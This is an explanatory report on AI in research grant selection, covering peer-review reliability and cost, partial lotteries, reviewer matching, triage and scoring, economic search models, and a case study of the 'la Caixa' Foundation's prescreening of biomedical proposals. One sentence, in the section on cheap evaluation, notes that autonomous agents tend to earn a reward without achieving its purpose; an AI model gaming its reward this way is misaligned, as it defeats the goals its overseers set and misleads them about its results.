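# Using AI to decide which research gets funded

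## How research money is allocated and where AI enters

Governments and charities pay for much of the world's research through competitive grants. Researchers propose projects, and a funder chooses which ones to pay for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through such grants, and the European Union's Horizon Europe programme will hand out nearly €100 billion. Some funders now use artificial intelligence in this process, mostly for clerical tasks, though a few let it influence who gets the money.

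Every grant depends on two decisions, priority setting and selection. Priority setting means deciding how much money goes to each field or problem, such as cancer or particle physics. Politicians and funders' boards make most of these decisions, weighing political and economic interests along with scientific ones. Selection means deciding which projects within a field get funded. Other researchers do most of this judging through peer review, usually with written reviews followed by a panel meeting. Governments increasingly steer budgets towards social goals while scientists still pick projects by scientific criteria, according to *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on AI that grew out of a project with 13 research funders.

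### One competition, from call to award

The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) is a good example because *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) uses its records for 2013 to 2018 and describes its procedure in detail. An applicant submits a case for support, a justification of the costs and several shorter statements, and may nominate two academic reviewers. ESRC staff make initial checks, then approach about five researchers in the hope of getting three usable reviews. The reviewers know who the applicant is but remain anonymous themselves. Each reviewer comments on originality, methods, value for money and likely results, and gives an overall grade from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).

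The council normally rejects a proposal whose grades average below 4.5. The remaining applicants get two pages to respond to their reviewers. Two panel members then read the whole file and score it out of ten, and the best-scored proposals go to the full panel, which has about 15 to 20 academics and a few people who use research in their work. The panel decides which proposals deserve funding and ranks them. A final committee, made up of the panel chairs and an ESRC official, decides the awards based on that ranking and the budget. The funding line is the point in the ranking where the money runs out. UKRI's *Peer review process*, a web page from the ESRC's parent body, describes much the same process.

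### What human review costs, and how well it works

Any machine has to be compared with this procedure as it actually performs, so the numbers matter.

Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panellists at two other UK research councils. The average application took £24,445 worth of people's time, about 3% of the sum requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so there were roughly four applications for each award, and their total cost came to 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost, reviewers 7% and panellists 4%. The response rate was only 11%, and the total excludes the funders' own staff, but the UK research councils reached the same 13% figure by a different method in 2006. In Austrian energy research, Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that a new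 proposal took about 50 working days to prepare, which meant about 300 person-days of preparation for each one funded.

An automatic reviewer could save only the reviewers' share of the cost. Replacing every reviewer and panellist in the UK sample with software would recover about 1.4% of the grant money. The rest of the cost comes from writing proposals, which is not all waste, since 80% of the applicants said that the writing had sharpened their thinking.

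Across the ESRC's 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals, Jerrim and de Vries found a correlation of only about 0.2 between different reviewers' scores for the same proposal, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single negative review of an otherwise well-rated proposal was associated with a drop in its chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%. Reviewers nominated by the applicants almost always gave high scores, which bore almost no relation to the independent reviewers' scores but still helped proposals get funded.

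Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging raises reliability, because if one review has reliability $r$, the mean of $n$ independent reviews has reliability $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$. These funders use three to five reviews per application, which gives a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", they would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Two other findings bear on AI. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so software that corrected for habitually harsh reviewers would reduce disagreement only slightly. Specialists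 also disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement at all. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, pointed out that all 25 applications had already won funding. Including only the best proposals removes most of the differences that reviewers could have agreed about, so the reliability estimate can fall to zero even when the reviewers are doing their job. Using complete sets of applications from the NIH and another US body, Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6.

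Both results are probably right. Reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones, and they have great trouble ranking the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of the poorer cases and in only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. (Low agreement is not universal. Reviewers for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants agreed closely, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme*.)

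The cutoff for funding usually falls among strong proposals, and which of them win can depend on who reviews them. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues, who simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won grants, 59% would have lost under some of the draws. Panel discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it did not produce agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported an agreement score of 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels after it, but −0.05 between one panel and another.

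Whether scores predict results is more disputed. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, analysed more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that those with better scores went on to produce more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. Much of this dispute is about which grants to count. As in the dispute about agreement, the signal is present across a wide range of quality but fades near the top. Fang and colleagues studied the range that matters when a funder can afford only the top 10 or 20% of applications.

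Neither side could see what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argued that this invalidates any test that relies on funded grants alone. Wang partly avoided the problem by using a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Among 10,625 rejected papers, those with the highest average scores later received more citations than a random sample from the same group. This is evidence that scores are informative even among rejected papers. However, a finished paper is surely easier to judge than a research plan, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

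### Partial lotteries

If luck already decides so much near the funding line, a funder could use it openly. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) argued for a modified lottery, now usually called a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the proposals below a quality threshold, and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one of its schemes this way, and Wang cites a survey in which the council's applicants favoured the idea by about two to one.

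Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, is less sure. Stafford studies judgement and decision making, and helped to evaluate a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. A rerun of the trial would very probably have picked different winners, and by the team's analysis no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. The averaging formula above assumes that disagreement is noise around a shared standard, but Stafford suspects that reviewers apply different standards. Stafford sees this as equally good reason to improve the evaluation or to give up on it. One suggestion is to ask reviewers only which proposals cannot work, perhaps the bottom 10%. Stafford guesses that better instructions and training might help too, though the studies gathered in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research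 Funds* (2024) found that training helped little or not at all.

A lottery costs almost nothing to run and gives no applicant an advantage, so an AI system meant to pick winners from among good proposals should at least choose better than chance.

### Where AI can enter

The possible uses of AI differ mainly in how much authority they take from people. Matching proposals to reviewers takes the least. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe software that the Swiss National Science Foundation already uses for this. The program converts the title and abstract of each proposal, and those of each potential reviewer's publications, into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts cover similar topics. It then assigns reviewers by closeness, subject to rules on workload and conflicts of interest, and staff check the result. The foundation tested several versions by measuring how often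 their top five reviewers overlapped with the ones people had chosen. The best version reached 92% in the life sciences and 88% in mathematics, natural sciences and technology, but 68% in the social sciences and humanities, where scholars write more books and publish more in languages other than English. Matching can still affect which proposals get funded, because when two reviewers of the same proposal agree as little as they did at the ESRC, the decision depends in good part on who reviews it.

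Screening comes next. In its simplest form, software checks eligibility and formatting. In a stronger form, called triage, it removes applications before full review based on their content. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has done this since 2023, with two people checking each rejection. Scoring goes further because the software does the reviewer's job. The likely tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read a proposal and write a grade and comments. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the traditional division of labour, in which staff handle administration and peers assess content, might still mark the limit of legitimate AI use, a limit that triage by content already exceeds.

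The last two uses concern priority setting. Software can forecast which fields will grow, or show a funder which topics its existing grants miss. A funder can also use such forecasts to decide which calls to open and how much money to put into them. A bad forecast can then leave a whole field short of money, whereas a bad match between reviewer and proposal harms one applicant. An expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies warned in 2022 that using forecasts this way could start a feedback loop, in which a system's past choices produce the data behind its next ones, as researchers move into fields with high predicted impact, perhaps at the expense of projects they would have thought of themselves. The panel also expected AI to spot existing trends better than emerging opportunities.

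Funders' rules on generative AI have mostly addressed individual reviewers who paste confidential proposals into chatbots. In June 2023 the NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. In December 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) barred reviewers from uploading proposals to tools it had not approved. UKRI told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in assessment, and in March 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines advising researchers not to rely on it substantially when evaluating proposals. These rules may have changed since, because funders revise them, and the Commission calls its own guidelines "living". A ban on reviewers' use of chatbots does not determine how a funder may use its own AI system.

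### What a machine can learn from

To train or test any of these systems, someone has to decide what a good outcome is, and there is no agreed measure of one. Stafford gives some reasons. People want different things from research, such as breakthroughs, help with present social problems or trained scientists. The payoff may take decades, and scholars may still argue about what a result means long after the project ends. There is also no common unit for comparing a project on medieval medicine with one in particle physics. Erosheva and colleagues similarly point out that grant review has no accepted gold standard against which to check the scores.

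Every system learns a proxy, a measurable stand-in for research value, and each of the usual proxies distorts the results in its own way. A model trained on citations learns what other researchers notice, which favours large and fashionable fields. A model trained on past awards learns what past panels liked, including their prejudices. Newman-Griffis and colleagues call this recycling the problems of the current research system, and they expect such models to do badly on radically new ideas. A model trained on thousands of reviewers' scores could be steadier than any one reviewer, since random differences in individual judgement would partly cancel out, but it would keep any bias the reviewers share. In a 2018 review of 105 studies, cited by Wang, Guthrie and colleagues concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work. A model that faithfully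 reproduced the average reviewer's judgement would apply that bias to every proposal it scored.

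## The economic case for cheaper evaluation

In the UK sample, replacing every reviewer and panellist with software would save only about 1.4% of the grant money, so the economic case for AI has to rest on other benefits. Supporters hope that cheap machine judgement would help funders pick better projects. They also want machines to read what nobody has time to read now, such as archives of old and rejected applications, and to help companies find uses for research sooner.

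### Mining the grant archives

The US government makes about 100,000 research awards a year, and for each one it usually turns down 4 to 12 other applications. In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data to Reveal Science Frontiers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, Ikeda and Thakur (2025) calculate how long one official would take to read them all. At ten minutes each, a single year's awards would take 16,667 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, and the rejected applications would take another 33 to 100 years.

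Ikeda and Thakur want the White House science office to oversee the development of AI tools across all the agencies that fund research. Agency staff would use them to find gaps and overlaps. One protein may matter in several organs, but officials who manage grants on one organ rarely know about studies of its role in the others. Reviewers could compare an application with everything the government currently funds, instead of only the projects they remember. Applicants could see summaries of similar ideas, including failed ones. The NIH already has a search tool for applicants, but it covers only funded projects, so someone who finds nothing similar can't tell whether the idea is new or the agency always rejects it. Companies and investors would get maps of funding trends and forecasts of when results on a topic such as solar-cell materials are likely to arrive.

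The memo's main precedent is a 2009 NIH program that sorts funded projects into spending categories by the terms they contain. It replaced a manual process and saved about $30 million a year in staff time. This is evidence that software can organise grant records cheaply, but sorting projects by topic is much easier than predicting which will succeed.

None of the proposed tools would grade applications, and Ikeda and Thakur ask for pilots first. Agencies would build the forecasting tools on part of the historical record and check them against the rest, and would test how the decision aids affect the people who use them. The use of rejected applications is the most original part of the plan, but these applications are also the hardest part to interpret. Ikeda and Thakur mention that a cluster of failures might mean that the science in a field is stuck or that funders have neglected an opportunity.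 These explanations would lead to opposite decisions, and agencies probably can't tell which is right from the text of the applications.

### Loosening senior researchers' hold on funding

In *Breaking the gatekeepers*, Mangalam (2025), who works on biomechanics at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, argues that the NIH's review panels protect established scientists and safe ideas. The article cites figures showing that researchers under 40 received 43% of the agency's standard project grants in 1980 and 29% in 2010. Mangalam contrasts this with AI research, where graduate students have led some of the biggest advances because experiments are quick, tools are free and money comes from many places. Mangalam argues that an AI reviewer could bring some of this openness to other fields, since it can ignore names and institutions and look for unusual combinations of ideas.

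The age figures are weak evidence against the panels because, as Mangalam acknowledges, scientists now also train for longer and become independent later. Mangalam suggests that less biased evaluation could get researchers their first major grant 5 to 7 years earlier, but gives no source or calculation for that figure.

Mangalam proposes that an algorithm first pick out proposals that look novel, interdisciplinary or potentially important. People then review anonymised versions of those proposals, while software monitors the panel's discussion for inconsistent scoring. Mangalam presents this as a complement to human expertise, but if people review only what the algorithm picks out, the algorithm also decides which proposals get a human review. Its novelty score would be another proxy, since an unusual combination of ideas may be brilliant or nonsense. Mangalam concedes that a model trained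 on past decisions could learn past exclusions, and suggests giving extra weight to under-represented applicants and a bonus for novelty. The article's most practical suggestion is a trial in which ordinary panels and an AI-assisted system judge matched sets of proposals side by side.

### Prioritized search

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model how better prediction could help discovery, which they treat as a search through many candidates when each test costs money. Their running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a particular protein. With $N$ chemical building blocks, each either in the molecule or not, there are $2^N$ possible molecules, far too many to test.

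A prediction, which may come from an AI system, a theory or a hunch, gives each candidate a probability of success, $q$. The searcher tests the candidates in order, from most to least promising. Each test costs $c$, measured as a fraction of the value of a success. The searcher stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's $q$ falls below $c$, because testing it would cost more than the expected return.

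Let $z^*$ be the last place in the ranking that is worth testing. The chance of a discovery is one minus the chance that every test fails:

$$F = 1-\prod_{z=1}^{z^*}(1-q_z)$$

The expected number of tests, $D$, is the sum of the chances of reaching each test, and the expected profit is $F - cD$.

In an invented example, a success is worth £1 million and a test costs £50,000, so $c$ is 0.05. There are 20 candidates. The base rate, meaning the share of all candidates that succeed, is 6% in one version of the problem and 4% in another. Without a useful prediction, every candidate has the same chance of success. A good prediction identifies four strong candidates and leaves the other 16 with a 2% chance each.

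| Base rate | Prediction | Candidates worth testing | Chance of a discovery | Expected cost of tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | none | 20 | 71% | £592,000 | £118,000 |
| 6% | good (four at 22%) | 4 | 63% | £143,000 | £487,000 |
| 4% | none | 0 | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| 4% | good (four at 12%) | 4 | 40% | £167,000 | £234,000 |

In the 4% problem, the good prediction justifies a search that would otherwise not be worth starting. In the 6% problem, it quadruples the profit but makes a discovery less likely, because the searcher skips the 16 candidates that are now known not to be worth the cost of a test. Testing all 20 anyway would give a 73% chance of a discovery. Total discoveries still increase if the savings go into similar searches elsewhere. The original £592,000 would pay for about four of the cheaper searches, which would yield 2.6 discoveries on average.

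Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that, if the number of tests stays fixed, better prediction makes a discovery more likely and quicker. This holds provided that, at every point down the list, the new ranking gives a higher chance of having already succeeded. If the searcher also changes the number of tests, a discovery may become more or less likely. *Superhuman science*, an earlier article by the same economists, likewise found that AI could increase or decrease the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

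Two extensions of the model are relevant to research funding. The first shows why it can be better to try the riskier of two projects first, even when their expected payoffs are equal. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a £10 million payoff and another has a 50% chance of £2 million. A win on the risky project ends the search, whereas after a win on the safe one the larger prize would still be worth pursuing. This is an economic argument against the conservatism of peer review. The second extension covers tests that are unlikely to succeed but produce data that improve later predictions. Private firms will tend to run too few of these tests because other researchers can use the data too, and Agrawal and colleagues see this as a reason for public subsidy.

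The model fits grant competitions only loosely. Funders usually commit to a batch of projects at once and wait years for the results, so they can't stop at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues analyse this as parallel testing, where each extra candidate is worth less because another in the batch may succeed anyway. In the 6% problem with no prediction, a searcher who had to choose all the tests in advance would run only three of the 20. Funders also want many successes on many problems, but in the basic model only one success has value.

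### When testing becomes the bottleneck

AI improves the ranking of research ideas, so laboratories need fewer tests per discovery. It also makes ideas easier to produce, so laboratories have more promising ones to test. Whether testing becomes the bottleneck depends on the balance between these effects.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They measure productivity at each stage and multiply the four numbers, so weakness at any stage lowers overall productivity. Improving one stage still helps, though, even if the others stay the same. If AI doubles the chance that a test succeeds, discoveries double even when laboratories run no more tests.

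Other models have harder limits. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the slowest tasks hold back all the others. Jones calculates that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%. The same arithmetic applies to a single project. If testing takes two thirds of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only one and a half times as fast.

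The value of cheaper evaluation depends on the field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) observes that mathematics has moved quickly partly because software can check a proof. Even in mathematics, computing costs can be high. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large team of AI agents running the most advanced models. At the other extreme, bringing a new drug to market costs around $2.6 billion by one estimate, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. A drought-resistant crop has to grow through one or more seasons in different climates before anyone knows whether it works. AI can now propose millions of new crystal structures, but people or robots still have to make them.

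Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays high. They warn that unless science changes how it allocates resources, automated ideas will just queue for laboratory testing instead. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), selection has to start before the laboratory, because each model call and simulation also costs something, and a research agent must decide when to stop thinking and run the experiment.

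The cost of producing ideas used to limit how many reached a funder. If that cost falls almost to zero, the quality of the ranking will decide what laboratories spend their time on, which is probably the best argument for investing in evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with a computer check first, then a small study, and a full trial only for what survives. The danger is that a good lead is rejected early, when the evidence is thinnest, and nobody runs the later test that would have exposed the mistake.

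### What a more accurate judge is worth

A simple calculation puts a number on accuracy. Suppose that the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that a judge's scores do too. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. A proposal with a score of $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The top 20% of scores average 1.40, so a funder that pays for the top 20% gets projects with an average quality of

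$$1.40\,\rho$$

standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 the gain is 0.28, and with 0.4 it is 0.56. A lottery gains nothing and a perfect judge gains 1.40. A proposal 0.28 above the mean is better than about 61% of all proposals, and one 0.56 above it is better than about 71%.

Accuracy therefore matters far more than the cost of reviewers. If one standard deviation of quality is worth as much as an average funded project, a fall of 0.01 in the judge's correlation with quality would cancel the 1.4% saving from replacing reviewers and panellists. If a standard deviation is worth only a twentieth of a project, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 would still be worth as much as that saving. A funder that buys AI to cut costs without checking its effect on accuracy could easily lose more in research value than it saves.

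The formula assumes a bell curve for convenience, but a few projects may account for most of the value of research. The gain would then depend heavily on whether the judge recognises those few. The formula also requires the correlation across all applications, while funders generally know the results only of those they funded.

### What averaging buys

Cheap reviews have another attraction, which is that a funder can afford to average a lot of them. If independent judges correlate with one another at $r$, the mean of $k$ judges correlates with the consensus at

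$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

where the consensus is the average that a very large number of similar judges would reach. (This is the square root of the reliability formula that applied to the Norwegian reviews.) At $r = 0.24$, a value within the range for single reviews in Norway, one judge correlates with the consensus at 0.49, three judges at 0.70 and ten at 0.87.

This argument also supports using more human reviewers. At the UK councils' costs, doubling the number of reviews would take only about another 0.9% of the money awarded. But it is hard to find enough people willing to review, which is not a constraint for software.

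Ten runs of the same LLM are not ten independent judges, however. Averaging removes the somewhat random variation between runs, but if the model misunderstands a method or overrates fluent writing, it will tend to do so every time. Suppose one run correlates with quality at 0.4 and the runs correlate with one another at 0.9. The average of endless runs would then correlate with quality at $0.4/\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.42. Three judges who were each as accurate as a single run, but whose errors were unrelated, would reach 0.60. A funder that pays for the top 20% would gain 0.59 standard deviations in quality from the endless runs and 0.84 from the three judges. These correlations are made up, and only trials with real proposals can supply the true ones. A mixture of different models would do better than one model to the extent that their mistakes differ.

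Averaging reviewers' scores also has a limit, because the consensus may be wrong. Suppose the consensus correlates with a project's eventual value at 0.5. If the average score of three reviewers correlates with the consensus at 0.70, it would correlate with value at only 0.35, and adding more reviewers could never raise that above 0.5.

### Cheap judgement of the wrong thing

The main objection to cheap evaluation is that it can scale up a bad objective as easily as a good one. In the drug example, everyone knows before the search begins that success means finding a molecule that binds. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gives for a problem that suits AI: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective and enough data. They add a fourth, that existing methods of prediction are poor. Grant selection plausibly meets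 the fourth, but it has no clear objective. If a funder ranks proposals by their expected citations, and the ranking and averaging both work perfectly, it will get more citations but not necessarily better research.

Some of what funders want may never appear in a project's results. The OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* stresses that governments also pay for research to train people, who learn by working on real projects. A project with dull findings may still produce several good scientists, but a system that scores proposals on expected discoveries would count it as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues accept that not every outcome can be reduced to economic value. They also note that autonomous agents are good at earning a reward without achieving its purpose, which is a hazard for any cheap automatic test.

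Defenders of machine evaluation can reply that human review has the same fault and costs more. Reviewers have no agreed objective either, and they have a documented bias against innovative work. Mangalam adds that a funder can measure an algorithm's bias and adjust for it, while committees rarely correct even the biases they know about. These are good reasons not to treat human review as a safe default.

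But it overlooks that disagreement among reviewers lets some undervalued proposals through. Suppose reviewers as a group consider a proposal exactly average, perhaps because they undervalue its originality. If the funder pays for the top 20% and reviewers correlate at 0.24, the proposal has a 17% chance of funding with one reviewer, 12% with three and 4% with ten. More precise scoring helps when the consensus is right, but it reduces the chance of funding a proposal that the consensus undervalues. A cheap, consistent machine trained to match the consensus would remove nearly all of that chance.

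To find out how often this happens, Mangalam suggests funding a random portion of the rejected proposals and seeing how they do. That would expose false rejections by both panels and algorithms. The sample wouldn't need to be enormous. If the judge's correlation with quality is 0.2, funded projects should be about 0.35 standard deviations better than rejected ones on average. A funder with plenty of ordinary awards for comparison would need around 64 random awards to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. It would need more if its measure of quality were noisy, as any such measure is likely to be.

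## The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening of biomedical proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI to help reject applications before peer review, and it has published enough about the system for outsiders to check parts of it. The system screens entries to CaixaResearch Health, a yearly competition for biomedical researchers in Spain and Portugal. Grants run for three years and are worth up to €500,000 for a single institution or €1 million for a consortium.

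Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation or its two AI suppliers, so they are assessing their own system, though they are frank about its mistakes. At the time, the competition received 500 to 700 applications a year and funded roughly 5% of them. About 200 outside experts scored the applications from 1 to 8, and around 80 applicants went on to interviews.

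Reviewers complained that the foundation often sent them weak, half-developed proposals. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a 2025 report in *Nature*, quotes Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation as saying that good reviewers are hard to find and will refuse if the workload is too big. The foundation already used AI to match proposals with reviewers, and it decided to try using it to identify weak ones too.

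### How the system flags a proposal

The system uses three language models, all much smaller than the ones behind chatbots. They sort text and don't write any. Two are versions of a model called BioLinkBERT and the third is BioELECTRA, and all three had already learned from biomedical papers. The foundation's team trained them further on the full texts of proposals from earlier rounds, together with the scores that peer reviewers had given. (The digest describes the training data as successful applications, but the models learned from weak ones as well.)

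Each model puts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 and the top class a score above 6.19. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, the system flags it. Otherwise the proposal goes to peer review as usual.

Two people who have served on the competition's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about the flag, the proposal goes to peer review. Otherwise, the foundation rejects it. This check also keeps the system within European data-protection law, which restricts decisions made by machines alone.

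Any one of the five judges can therefore save a proposal, but their judgments are not independent. Two of the models share the same base, all three models learned from the same scores, and the human readers helped to choose past winners. All five could reject an unusual proposal for the same reason.

The models receive no names or other personal data. They have no criteria for good science and use only statistical similarities to past proposals. To explain a flag, the team reruns the models on single sections of the proposal, or on the whole text with one section removed. In one example, removing the section on ethical and social issues improved the proposal's score. The applicant can then see which section lowered the score, but not what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this the system's major limitation.

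The team retrains the models every year. Removed proposals never get a peer-review score, so the team plans to treat them as further examples of weak proposals. If a removal was a mistake, the next model will be trained on that mistake, which creates a small feedback loop.

This approach needs many past proposals that have a similar structure and were judged by stable criteria. The foundation's innovation programme did not meet these requirements. In 2026, the foundation rejected 94 of 579 applications to its new HealthCare Research competition, all on formal grounds, according to its *Results of the Call* (2026). The foundation uses AI for other tasks in that competition. Under its guidelines, software checks reports for errors and inconsistencies before reviewers submit them, and helps staff compile feedback for applicants.

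### The 2022 trial

In 2022 the foundation ran the system alongside the normal process without letting it affect any decisions. Reviewers scored all 546 proposals, so the foundation could later see how the flagged ones had done. All three models flagged 116 proposals. The human readers would have reinstated 30 of these, and the other 86, one of which won a grant, would have been removed.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report counts like these rather than an accuracy rate, but the counts can be compared with chance. If 5% of all applicants won that year, a random 86 proposals would have included about four winners, and would have included one or none about 6% of the time. The grant results are therefore only moderate evidence that the system does better than random selection. Interviews are a better test because more applicants reach them. A random 116 proposals would have included about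 17 that reached the interviews, but they mention only one among the 116 flagged. The models can clearly identify proposals that reviewers will score badly.

The human readers did less well. None of the 30 proposals they reinstated reached an interview, and both readers agreed to remove the one flagged proposal that won a grant. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and told them that the pile contained both kinds. They dismissed one of these, which also won a grant. Both winners looked very different from the programme's usual successes, and peer reviewers had worried that the flagged one would have only local impact.

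At a workshop after the trial, the readers said that knowing about the flags might have prejudiced them, and they discussed working without that knowledge. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that people in this position have an incentive to go along with an algorithm, because they have to justify disagreeing with it. But they object that readers who didn't know about the flags would have to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose. They prefer to remind readers that wrongly removing a proposal may lose a valuable project, which is far worse than wasting a few reviews on one that was wrongly reinstated.

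Readers dismissed one winning proposal that the software had not flagged, which suggests that deference to the software is only part of the problem. A quick reading can also miss a good proposal. The foundation could measure both effects by mixing more unflagged proposals into the pile and comparing how often readers dismiss flagged and unflagged ones.

The system went live in the 2023 round, when it flagged 98 of 493 proposals and the readers reinstated 35. One of those reached an interview but did not win. Over the two rounds, 65 reinstated proposals led to one interview and no grants. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think these cases show how important the readers are. So far, though, the readers have mostly reinstated proposals that failed, as the models predicted. Since winners are probably rare among flagged proposals, 65 cases are too few to show whether the readers would reinstate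 one.

### The 2025 round

The *Nature* report gave figures for a round with 714 applications. These match the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025), so this is the round that closed in November 2024, with winners due to be announced in June 2025. The models flagged 122 applications, of which the readers reinstated 46 and rejected 76. The remaining 638 applications went to peer review, and 34 won grants.

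| Round | Applications | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed | Share of flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

People overturned 38% of the flags in 2025, so they were not simply accepting the software's decisions. This isn't the models' error rate, because one reader's doubt is enough to reinstate an application, whether or not the flag was wrong. For the same reason, it overstates how often an individual reader disagreed with the software. If the two readers never doubted the same flag, each doubted 19% of the flags on average.

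The screening saved a modest amount of work. Each application needs at least three peer reviews, so removing 76 saved about 228 reviews, or 11% of the total, but the foundation needed 244 shorter readings, two for each flagged application. The 284 peer reviewers averaged nearly seven applications each, instead of the seven and a half they would have averaged without the screening. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues put the cost of the whole selection process at about 3% of the programme's funding. Cutting 11% of the reviews would therefore save at most 0.3% of the funding, before subtracting the cost of the models and the readers.

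Many readers at the workshop doubted that the system was worthwhile for a programme of this size. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the screening. The foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' workload helps, and that larger programmes could use the same method. It rejected the lottery because about 30% of proposals were still immature when they reached peer review.

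The foundation also ruled out a lottery after peer review because interviews change the ranking so much. In 2020, interviews moved applicants by an average of 3.79 places out of 12. Random shuffling would move them by an average of 3.97, so the reviewers' ranking of the finalists barely predicted the interview results. Perhaps interviewers learn things that a written proposal can't show, or perhaps one of the rankings is mostly noise. Either way, it makes sense to use models trained on reviewers' scores only to catch weak proposals, since reviewers agree much more about those.

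The number of applications has since grown by more than the screening removes. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) for the health competition, 800 people applied in the latest round. The foundation removed 78 flagged applications after two human readings, and one more applicant withdrew after being flagged. That left 721 for peer review, 83 more than the year before, and 32 won grants. The results do not include the total number of flags, so the overturn rate can't be calculated and compared with earlier years.

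### Measuring false rejections

The 2025 figures don't show how many of the 76 rejected applications would have won, because those applications never went to peer review. About four would have won if they were as good as the rest, or about one at the rate in the 2022 trial. The budget was roughly fixed, so any extra winner would probably have displaced another. When the screening rejects an application that would have won, the programme therefore loses only the difference in value between that project and the one funded instead, but the applicant loses a grant worth €780,000 on average.

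Some indirect evidence comes from 2023, when proposals flagged by only one or two of the models went to peer review as usual. Just one of them reached an interview, and it did not win funding. Proposals flagged by all three models are presumably weaker still. This is reassuring about ordinary weak proposals, but less so about unusual ones, which all three models may get wrong.

The foundation could test the screening directly by taking a random sample of flagged proposals, recording what the two readers decided about each, and sending all of them to peer review. The reviewers and interviewers would not know which proposals were in the sample, and those proposals could win grants like any others. The results would show how often the models were wrong and how many of those mistakes the readers caught.

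Winning is rare, which makes it difficult to measure how often the screening removes a proposal that would have won. If the foundation reviewed $n$ removed proposals and none won, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about $3/n$. For the 76 proposals removed in 2025, that limit is almost 4%. Getting it below 2% would take about 150 proposals, or two years' removals.

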